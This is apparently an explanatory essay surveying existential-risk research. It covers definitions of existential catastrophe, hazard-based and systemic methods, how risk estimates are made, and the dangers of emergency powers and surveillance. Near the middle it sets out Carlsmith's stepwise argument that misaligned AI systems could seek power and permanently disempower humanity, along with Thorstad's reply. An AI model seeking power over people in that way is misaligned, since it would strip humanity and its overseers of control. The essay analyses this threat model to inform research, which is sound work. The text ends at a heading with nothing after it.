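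Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the answer depends on how likely recovery was at the time of the war. If the survivors had only a 20% chance of ever rebuilding, the war would destroy about 80% of the future's expected value and so be an existential catastrophe, even if they later rebuilt. The recovery would then be an "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event that greatly increases expected value.

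It also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. In Thorstad's model, a constant one-in-six risk of extinction per century gives humanity a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years. If the dark age carried the same risk and contained too few people to add much value, it would reduce the future's expected value by 84%, even if any survivors were certain to recover.

The definitions differ most on the equitable society. Bostrom classes it as "permanent stagnation", together with a collapse into primitive conditions. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find it strange to put such a society in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Their objection is fair because Bostrom calls stagnation "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. Sharing a category would not imply this by itself, since "crime" includes both theft and murder.

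Ord would count the society as an existential catastrophe if it gave up technological progress irrevocably and our potential was much greater. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time but may lose a great deal later.

An expected-value definition requires us to compare the society with what we would otherwise expect. Suppose the society would contain 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's Earth-only figure. That is a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, so by that comparison almost all the expected value would be lost. But if we expected only the 50 billion lives in Thorstad's constant-risk model, the society would have 200,000 times as many, and its arrival would be a eucatastrophe.

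How progress stops may matter too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to think about events than about things that fail to happen. A world government's permanent ban on research would be an event, but if people just never invented much more, it would be hard to say when the catastrophe took place.

Such a society may not be realistic anyway. Bostrom thinks a plateau becomes less likely the longer it has to last. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) also considers it unlikely that civilisation will stay broadly as it is into the distant future.

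The best argument against counting only extinction is a thought experiment by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. A dictatorship rules the world for thousands of years, with no chance of rebellion, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though the dictatorship did most of the damage when it took power.

Bostrom and Ord would both count the takeover as an existential catastrophe if it was permanent. Bostrom excludes a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. A regime that people have a slight chance of escaping is harder to classify. If they do escape, the loss was not permanent, but they had good reason to fear that it would be. Ord says that a remote chance of recovery doesn't rule out an existential catastrophe.

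Humanity's replacement by flourishing successors counts as an existential catastrophe only if the definition is about *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom thinks that permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. He and Ord would both worry if the successors were machines without feelings, because even a rich and capable civilisation would then have nobody to enjoy its wealth.

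Humanity's successors might kill all 8 billion of us and then flourish. Under a definition based only on the total value of the future, this might not be an existential catastrophe. It would still be a global catastrophe by any threshold, and on many person-affecting views hardly anything could be worse. That is a good reason to study human extinction separately, whatever else the field includes.

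### What does it mean to lose potential?

Ord deliberately leaves "potential" without a precise definition. Greaves considers three meanings. If it means the best future that is still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow destroys no potential, because the best future remains possible. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the dictatorship again destroys little potential, because people who acted that well would not keep it in place. The third meaning is expected value, which Greaves concludes is the right one, though she thinks it would be clearer to use the term "expected value" itself.

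She measures the share of value that an event destroys as:

(expected value before − expected value after) / (expected value before − value if humanity died out at once)

Greaves specifies that this immediate extinction is painless. An event is an existential catastrophe if the share is large. She suggests a threshold of 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, and immediate extinction has a value of 0. A dictatorship then takes over. The table shows the share of the future's expected value that is lost, depending on the chance of overthrow and the total value of life under the regime if it lasts.

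| Chance of overthrow | Value if the regime lasts | New expected value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 5.95 | 94% |
| 30% | 5 | 33.5 | 66.5% |
| 1% | −20 | −18.8 | 119% |

The regime in the middle row is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. The one in the last row is worse than extinction.

This method assumes that premature extinction would be terrible. Greaves points out that some people with person-affecting views deny this, as do some who care most about suffering or about the harm humans do to animals. They would need a different benchmark, but they could still want a category broader than extinction, because they might consider a permanent dictatorship terrible even if extinction troubled them less.

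A definition based on expected value also has to specify which probabilities to use. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, although only its inner circle knows this. If everyone else later finds out, their expectations for the future will fall sharply, but the catastrophe happened when the regime took over. She therefore considers what an event would cause, given the available evidence, and sets aside what people would learn from it.

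Judging events by their actual results would avoid the need for probabilities, but then helping someone across the road could count as an existential catastrophe if it started a chain of accidents that ended in a dictatorship a century later.

Greaves's preferred definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The word "permanent" excludes a scenario in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. Greaves accepts that this could be as bad as extinction, but she leaves it out because it is unrealistic and researchers need to concentrate on threats that might happen.

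### Hidden values and unclear thresholds

Cremer and Kemp think these definitions are neutral only in theory. Ord doesn't specify what our potential is, but the last chapter of his book dwells on space expansion and transhumanist hopes. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They object that he never explains why farming, cities or writing would bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might doubt that they do. In one respect Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition, because he is open about his transhumanism and readers can take it into account.

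Their more practical complaint is that the definition based on lost potential doesn't specify how much potential must be lost, how sure we must be that the loss is permanent, or how likely the outcome must be before we call it an existential risk. Without these thresholds, two researchers can examine the same threat and reach opposite conclusions, with no way to settle the disagreement.

Ord deliberately leaves the thresholds vague, saying only that "very little remains" of our potential after an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks a vague threshold suits a vague concept. That may be good enough for philosophy, but it is a problem for risk assessment. Agreeing on a 90% threshold wouldn't solve it, because nobody can measure the expected value of the future. The thresholds for a global catastrophe are just as arbitrary, but researchers can at least count deaths.

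An extinction-only definition specifies how much has to be lost and for how long, which answers two of Cremer and Kemp's three questions. It doesn't specify how likely the loss has to be, so researchers still have to decide whether a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction deserves their attention.

### Safety first, values later

Ord has a plan for dealing with disagreement about values. *What is existential security* quotes the three phases of his strategy for humanity. People should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low, then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what humanity's potential is, and finally achieve that potential.

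Existential security doesn't require removing all risk. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp object that Ord's plan is in the wrong order. To know whether existential risk is low, people have to know what would count as an existential catastrophe. That depends on what humanity's potential is, which Ord wants people to decide only after the risk is low.

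Cremer and Kemp also doubt that people can make the world safe without choosing between conflicting values. A transhumanist may think slowing technology puts our potential at risk, while others see the danger in speeding it up. Ord recommends research into making advanced AI safe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why he doesn't recommend delaying or stopping its development. They suspect that the techno-utopian approach has already influenced his choice.

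The best reply is that we can protect our options before we agree on which to choose. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply uncertain about what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to find out and to act on what we learn. An asteroid that killed everyone would end that ability whatever the right values are. Cremer and Kemp concede that people with very different values could agree to prevent an asteroid strike or a nuclear winter, but they expect much less agreement about other futures.

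This reply also applies to Ord's view of collapse. Someone who would be happy to live without agriculture can still object to a collapse that permanently prevents anyone from choosing otherwise. Similarly, the equitable society would keep its options open if it could take up new technology whenever it wanted, but would lose them if a law that nobody could repeal prevented this.

Keeping options open still favors some values over others, however. Bostrom wants humanity to have far more technology and resources, partly because they would give it more choices. People who think we would be better off without some of those choices will disagree. Ord's plan also has an internal conflict, because the safest way to deal with a dangerous technology might be to ban it forever, which would close off an option. The plan works well for threats that would destroy nearly everything anyone values, but people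 can't postpone every argument about values until they are safe.

### Four separate subjects

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four areas:

- *Extinction ethics* is the study of how good or bad human extinction would be on different ethical views.
- *Existential ethics* is the study of the ethical implications of different forms of society, both now and in the far future.
- The study of *catastrophic risks* covers the causes and probability of global catastrophes.
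- The study of *extinction risks* covers whatever makes human extinction more likely, including global catastrophes.

Epidemiologists could estimate how many people an engineered virus might kill, and other scientists could study whether small groups of survivors would die out, without taking a view on how many happy people could live in the galaxy. Philosophers could discuss how bad extinction would be, and whether it would be right to keep every laboratory under permanent surveillance to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp accept that the areas would overlap here, because people need ethics to judge whether a precaution is worth its drawbacks and dangers.

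The division would prevent some common mistakes. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it includes collapse and dystopia. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also recommend saying "extinction risk" when people mean extinction, because everyone understands the term.

But the four areas leave out the important question of how likely some dystopias are. A worldwide dictatorship might take power without killing many people, so its probability would not belong under catastrophic or extinction risks. Cremer and Kemp suggest that existential ethics could start by identifying dystopias that most ethical views reject. Someone would then have to estimate their probability, which would amount to a fifth area.

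### Is extinction a neutral choice?

A field that studied only extinction would miss other outcomes that may be as bad. Besides dictatorship, Greaves mentions a war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level and never rebuilding, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. How much the field would miss depends partly on how likely these outcomes are. If civilisation nearly always recovered from collapse and no dictatorship could last, an extinction-only definition would leave out very little. Baum and colleagues note that a total utilitarian could reasonably put extinction first if nothing else could change civilisation's long-term path.

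Choosing to study extinction is a value judgement. Bostrom points out that what we regard as a risk depends on what we value. People celebrated the eradication of smallpox, for example, because they did not value the virus. Focusing on *Homo sapiens* is another value judgement, and it becomes awkward over very long periods because Baum and colleagues expect genetic drift to turn our descendants into a different species.

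Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. Their approach still has an advantage, because researchers need values to decide that extinction is worth studying but not to decide whether it has happened. With Ord's definition, or Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, researchers also need values to decide whether an existential catastrophe has happened.

Other outcomes can share this advantage if researchers describe them in neutral terms. Bostrom notes that permanent stagnation is already a descriptive category, because we could tell whether a civilisation had reached technological maturity without believing that it should. Researchers could also define collapse by population and technology, and dictatorship by whether anyone can remove the rulers. Greaves similarly suggests keeping a definition of existential catastrophe based on value, and using the ethical debate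 to choose particular outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, for separate and more neutral study. Cremer and Kemp could accept most of that research programme without accepting her definition.

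## Do the two framings lead to different ways of studying the risks?

Whichever outcomes researchers worry about, they have to work out how those outcomes could happen. One method is to list hazards, such as asteroids, nuclear war and engineered viruses, and ask whether each could end humanity. The other starts with the world those hazards would strike. Disaster researchers and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, study hazard, exposure and vulnerability together, along with the risks people create by responding. The two methods do not correspond closely to longtermism and risk analysis, respectively.

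### Going through the hazards

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes of human extinction, in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, mostly follows the first method. Some hazards look very unlikely to kill everyone directly. A natural pandemic would have to reach nearly all humans and kill or sterilise nearly all of them, and he knows of no credible work that explains how one could. Stars explode close enough to strip away much of the ozone layer only once every 250 to 500 million years.

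Nuclear war is harder to judge. One team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another team expects much less smoke. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion survivors.

The hazards that remain are mostly new technologies. Besides AI, they include "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work to create them, because the bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

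ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that many of these threats could cause a global catastrophe but probably couldn't end the species on their own, so he also considers combinations of threats. For example, the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit a world already under stress from enormous volcanic eruptions in what is now India.

### Two ways to classify what goes wrong

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides each scenario into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. When a large asteroid hits, for example, the critical system is food production. The damage spreads because dust in the atmosphere blocks sunlight everywhere, and prevention fails because people can't deflect the asteroid.

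The critical systems range from the body's cells to electricity grids. Failures can spread through air and water, through transport and digital networks, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideas. Avin and colleagues sort eight scenarios by the critical system affected and how the failure spreads, and find that very different hazards can cause damage in the same way. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all cut off sunlight for years, so growing food without sunlight could help against all three.

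They don't classify the eight scenarios by the third part, because each scenario would then split into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that starts because nobody monitored farm animals needs different precautions from one that starts with a laboratory leak, even if the viruses are identical.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, classify weaknesses instead of scenarios. They write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. An earthquake in an empty desert harms nobody, and one beneath a city of sturdy buildings harms few people. Nobody has units for these three quantities on a global scale, so the formula can't be used to calculate risk, but it is a reminder that a modest hazard can do great harm if vulnerability and exposure are large.

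They sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

| Type | Why the weakness exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It is part of being human | People need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | People failed to act | Nobody has developed enough alternative food for a volcanic winter |
| Active | People acted without enough care | Centralised power grids are vulnerable to solar storms |
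| Intentional | People keep it on purpose | Nuclear missiles are ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

Laws and institutions can help most with the last three rows. Exposure can also be deliberate. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city would remain unsafe. People had reasons to live there that mattered to them more than safety.

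Liu and colleagues call slow collapses from such weaknesses "boring apocalypses". They accept that vulnerability hardly matters for a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, because no society could be sturdy enough to survive.

### One eruption, studied both ways

Volcanologists rank eruptions on a scale from 0 to 8. Each of the higher steps means about ten times more ejected material. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland was a 4. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was an 8, roughly ten thousand times larger. Recent evidence suggests that Toba did not come close to wiping out humanity, though scientists once thought it had, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction. Someone looking for hazards that could end the species would therefore exclude Eyjafjallajökull.

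Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2022), in *Lower magnitude volcanic eruptions as Global Catastrophic Risk*, study the same eruption by examining the systems it disrupted. The hazard was modest, but the ash closed European airspace, so exposure was high. Many companies were vulnerable because they held little stock and relied on just-in-time deliveries. According to PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, the eruption grounded more than 100,000 flights and cost the world economy over $5 billion.

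Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points", including the Strait of Malacca and the Mediterranean, where important infrastructure converges near volcanoes capable of moderate eruptions. Shipping lanes, submarine cables and air routes could fail together. Mani says in an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge that catastrophe is more likely to come from moderate eruptions than from colossal ones.

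Moderate eruptions are certainly more frequent than large ones, but the 2010 eruption is weak evidence that one could cause a global catastrophe. It cost $5 billion, a two-thousandth of the $10 trillion that is the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Ships can also sail around a blocked strait, at some expense. A moderate eruption would probably have to coincide with another crisis, such as a war or a failed harvest, to cause much more damage.

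The systemic method is still useful for identifying measures that reduce harm from several hazards, which the list misses. Spare cables, alternative routes and larger stocks would help after an eruption, a cyberattack or a blockade.

### How the ranking changes

Climate change is a more important test because the stakes are higher and the literature is much larger. It ranks low as a direct cause of extinction. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change this century at about one in 1,000. The IPCC's likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.5 to 4°C. In one model, some clouds break up at 1,300 parts per million, more than four times the pre-industrial level, and this adds another 8°C, but the result is very uncertain.

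Climate change ranks much higher as a contributor to other disasters. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports an emerging consensus that it is unlikely to cause catastrophe through any single impact. The danger comes from several stresses acting together, and one review cited in the paper ranks food insecurity as the most worrying. Responses to climate change also carry risk. If people cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and a war stopped the spraying, temperatures could rise very quickly.

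The indirect risk from climate change could be much larger than the direct risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct risk is 0.1% and all other existential risks come to 16%. If climate change is responsible for a twentieth of that 16%, because it makes wars and reckless technologies more likely, the indirect risk is 0.8%, eight times the direct one.

In *The Precipice*, Ord makes a similar calculation for war between great powers, guessing that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if everyone knew that no such war would happen. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7%, or 17 times the 0.1% he attributes directly to nuclear war.

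The table compares the two approaches for five threats.

| Threat | As a direct cause of extinction | As a contributor to other disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate eruption | No plausible route | Interrupts trade, flights and communications |
| Natural pandemic | Very unlikely | Weakens societies that face other threats |
| Climate change | Very unlikely | Causes food shortages and may lead to conflict or risky geoengineering |
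| Nuclear war | Unlikely | Leaves survivors much less able to deal with anything else |
| Advanced AI | Disputed, but the largest risk on Ord's list | May speed up weapons research or military escalation |

Contributions of this kind can easily add up to more than 100%. If a drought leads to a war that neither side would otherwise have fought, preventing either one would prevent the deaths, so the drought and the war each count as contributing 100% of them. To set a budget, people also need to know which is cheaper to prevent.

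### Where does one in six come from?

Ord estimated each hazard separately and then judged the total. For natural hazards, he could use humanity's record of survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, which puts the natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 per century. This is close to Ord's figure of one in 10,000 per century. If the risk had been much higher, our ancestors probably wouldn't have lasted this long. Baum has objected that early humans' survival is little evidence of how an eruption or asteroid would interact with fragile modern systems.

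For new technologies, Ord had no such record and relied on judgement. He put the risk at one in ten for AI and one in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. Together these three come to 16% if they are independent. Changing the AI estimate to one in 100 lowers that total to 7.5%, so more than half of the 16% depends on one judgement.

Ord says his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. He also assumes that people will respond to the dangers. Without a serious effort, he would put the total nearer one in three.

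ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a 2008 survey of experts gave a similar figure, a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. This is weak confirmation, because Ord later worked at the Oxford institute that ran the survey, and the survey's organisers advised caution about the results.

One way to make such a judgement easier to check is to divide it into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the risk that AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070:

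1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building ones with the right goals is much harder than building ones that only seem to have them (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has lost all control (40%).
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

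Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Halving all six would reduce the 5% by a factor of 64, to about 0.08%. Dividing the estimate into steps shows where people disagree, but it doesn't provide the evidence needed to settle those disagreements.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the third and fourth steps. Power is useful for almost any goal, but he argues this doesn't mean that AI systems would disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He says Carlsmith's conclusion requires showing that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would accept a catastrophe.

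Thorstad is right that usefulness alone doesn't establish this, but some of his evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to how a more capable system would act with real power.

### What the evaluations found

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, concluded that no existing estimate of extinction risk was based on a rigorous and suitable method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the number depended at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct link to a model, data or formal argument.

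They rated the main methods informally. "Accessible" here means that a small research group could use the method.

| Method | Rigorous? | Handles uncertainty? | Accessible? | Useful for policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also model how causes affect one another | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
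| Adapting an established scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The methods that are easiest to use are mostly the weakest. Ord's total falls largely in the fifth row, although he explains his reasoning at much greater length than many others who offer such numbers. Beard and colleagues also complain that researchers in the field often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist.

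Estimates based on data can still differ widely. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a global pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escaped. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Near misses can help researchers estimate the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size will hit the Earth. There is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century, and if none did, someone who looked only at impacts might conclude that the risk was zero. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate. Researchers have used near misses in the same way for nuclear war, but it is harder to judge how close a false alarm came to starting a war than to measure how far away an asteroid was.

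Surveys have a less obvious problem. Imagine asking three experts for the chance that people build superintelligent AI, and for the chance that it then kills everyone:

| Expert | It is built | It then kills everyone | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives a risk of 25%. But multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median gives 9%. A report could publish either figure as the experts' view.

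The wording of the question also affected the answers in the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad ranged from 38% to 51% across the wordings.

Beard and colleagues recommend more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. A 2022 forecasting tournament tried something similar over several months. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a gap that debate had barely narrowed. Structured discussion can't guarantee agreement when people lack shared evidence, though it can make them explain their reasoning.

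In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum (2020) argues that researchers can't separate the probability of a catastrophe from its severity. "The probability of nuclear war" covers wars with anything from one explosion to thousands, and the chance that such a war ends humanity depends on how many there are and how well the survivors cope. Even researchers who study one hazard at a time have to study vulnerability to estimate how well survivors would cope.

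### Does the method follow from the framing?

Jehn and colleagues confirm that the field began mostly by studying separate hazards and later broadened. They searched for documents that use the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", found 3,437, and grouped them by how many references they shared. The number published each year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, and climate change is the second most common subject. Food security after global disasters has been a distinct subject since 2015.

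The search found surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse, and papers on nuclear war didn't form a group of their own. This is partly because of the search terms, since scientists studied nuclear war for decades before anyone coined them, and many still don't use them. The search also missed much of the technical work on AI safety, which researchers often publish on online forums. The quarter devoted to AI therefore doesn't measure how much attention AI receives compared with other threats.

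In the literature they did find, the two methods don't divide neatly by framing. *The Precipice*, the best-known hazard-by-hazard assessment, shares so many references with work on food and resilience that the software grouped them together. Jehn and colleagues report that the early texts on existential risk directly inspired the food research. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of longtermist work, paid for their review, which recommends closer links with the study of systemic risk.

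Longtermists have also developed systemic methods. Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction: preventing a catastrophe, stopping it from spreading worldwide, and making sure that some people survive. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing once the previous one has failed, the risk of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk of extinction, so a longtermist has as much reason to study resilience as to study the hazard.

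Risk analysts often study one hazard at a time, as Posner did. They also rely on judgement to assess events that have never happened, which is why Shulman and Thornley used Ord's estimates.

The framing influences which outcomes researchers look for. An analyst who counts deaths among the living has good reason to study an interruption to trade that might starve 50 million people. A longtermist may be less interested unless the interruption could also lead to permanent collapse. This makes hazard lists more attractive to longtermists, though they can use other methods too.

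### In defence of the list

Extinction is hard to cause because it would require killing everyone, including people on remote islands, at polar research stations and in farming villages that hardly depend on world trade. If a financial crash or a failed power grid started a cascade of shortages, it would hit cities hardest and weaken as it reached people who grow their own food. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats in combination. Anyone concerned only with extinction may therefore be right to give most of their attention to a few hazards that could reach everyone, such as a hostile superintelligence or mirror bacteria.

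This makes systemic research more valuable for global catastrophes and lasting collapse than for extinction. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate extinction from other outcomes and to pay more attention to vulnerability, but defining an outcome more narrowly leaves fewer cascades that could cause it.

Systemic claims are also difficult to test. Eight threats can combine in 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and researchers have little or no data on most of these combinations. Liu and colleagues' examples of vulnerability include monoculture farming, distrust of governments and social norms that encourage large families. Any of these might contribute to a disaster, but the classification doesn't indicate how much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra complexity makes it harder to decide what to do. Researchers can test parts of a systemic model on smaller events, such as the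 2010 eruption or COVID-19, but they can't be sure a much larger shock would spread the same way.

Hazard lists have testable parts too, and those have led to some clear successes. Astronomers have now tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, which didn't require a theory of how civilisations collapse. Ord puts the chance that one of that size strikes in the next century at one in 120,000.

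The two methods are most useful together. For example, Avin and colleagues' classification shows that growing food without sunlight would help with three hazards, but they warn that this doesn't make it a priority, because its value also depends on probability, effectiveness and cost. Estimates of the chance of an eruption as large as Toba range from one in 60,000 to one in 600 per century. Ord's 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war is at least 30 times as high as the eruption estimates, and 6,000 times as high as the figure for asteroids. If those estimates are roughly right, and such a war would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, nearly all the value of growing food without sunlight comes from protecting people after a nuclear war.

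## Which framing is safer to put in the hands of governments?

Food stockpiles do little harm if the disaster never comes, but other precautions might do more. A government trying to prevent extinction could put everyone under surveillance, attack a country that was developing a dangerous technology, or suspend elections. Response risk on this scale depends partly on what officials think is at stake.

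### How leaders could misuse astronomical stakes

Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach carries an especially high response risk. If 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, a measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten million saves a billion lives in expectation. An official who reasoned only in this way could accept almost a billion deaths to achieve that cut. With Thorstad's figure of 50 billion future lives, the same cut saves only 5,000, so the danger comes mainly from how many future lives are assumed.

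Cremer and Kemp don't accuse longtermists of wanting this. They point out that Marx never meant communism to justify brutal dictatorships, but Stalin used it that way. A leader who used the longtermist argument would also be hard to refute, because nobody can measure a one-in-ten-million change in risk.

Emergency powers let a government set aside ordinary laws and oversight during a crisis, and they often outlast it. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and made most of its temporary surveillance provisions permanent in 2006. Cremer and Kemp also cite the Roman Republic and Weimar Germany, where the routine use of emergency powers helped end republican government. They call the habit of reasserting authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex", and argue that it can make the crisis worse. In one study of natural disasters, more people died where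 the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't establish that the powers caused the deaths, because governments may well take more powers when a disaster is worse in ways that are hard to measure.

The nearest precedent for a policy against extinction is the American response to nuclear weapons. The United States gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, and made its armed forces and intelligence agencies more secretive than ever before. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy". Cremer and Kemp conclude that the country became less democratic and not necessarily safer.

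Cremer and Kemp also object to who would do the steering. They borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They think existential risk researchers fit this definition, and very rich donors supply much of the field's money. The researchers' ideas have already reached Boris Johnson, when he was British prime minister, and a report by the UN Secretary-General. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular theory may still be true, but a government that acts on one imposes it on everybody else.

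### What Bostrom proposed

Critics of longtermism often cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) as evidence of where longtermism leads. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

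Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the easy method secret, but other physicists would soon have worked it out. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

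The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
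- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four ways the world could be vulnerable.

| Kind of vulnerability | Imagined example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Surveillance that lets police stop an attack in preparation, in every country |
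| Powerful states gain by attacking | Whoever strikes first in a nuclear war survives almost unharmed | A global authority that can ban and inspect weapons |
| Many small harms add up | The world warms by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | A global authority that makes every country cut emissions |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the Earth | More caution, provided that less careful people don't follow |

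Only the longtermist framing regularly leads to proposals for watching everyone. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

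Bostrom also thinks governments might have to build the surveillance system in advance. The time between the discovery of an easy way to kill millions and its first use could be days or even hours, which is too short to set one up. A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off until it was needed. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to turn the system on.

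He considers the alternatives weaker. Changing people's motives would do little if mass destruction were easy, because a single remaining attacker might be enough to cause it. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to attack would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He supports slowing down particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, but considers a complete halt to invention unrealistic and ruinously expensive.

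### Is this a longtermist argument?

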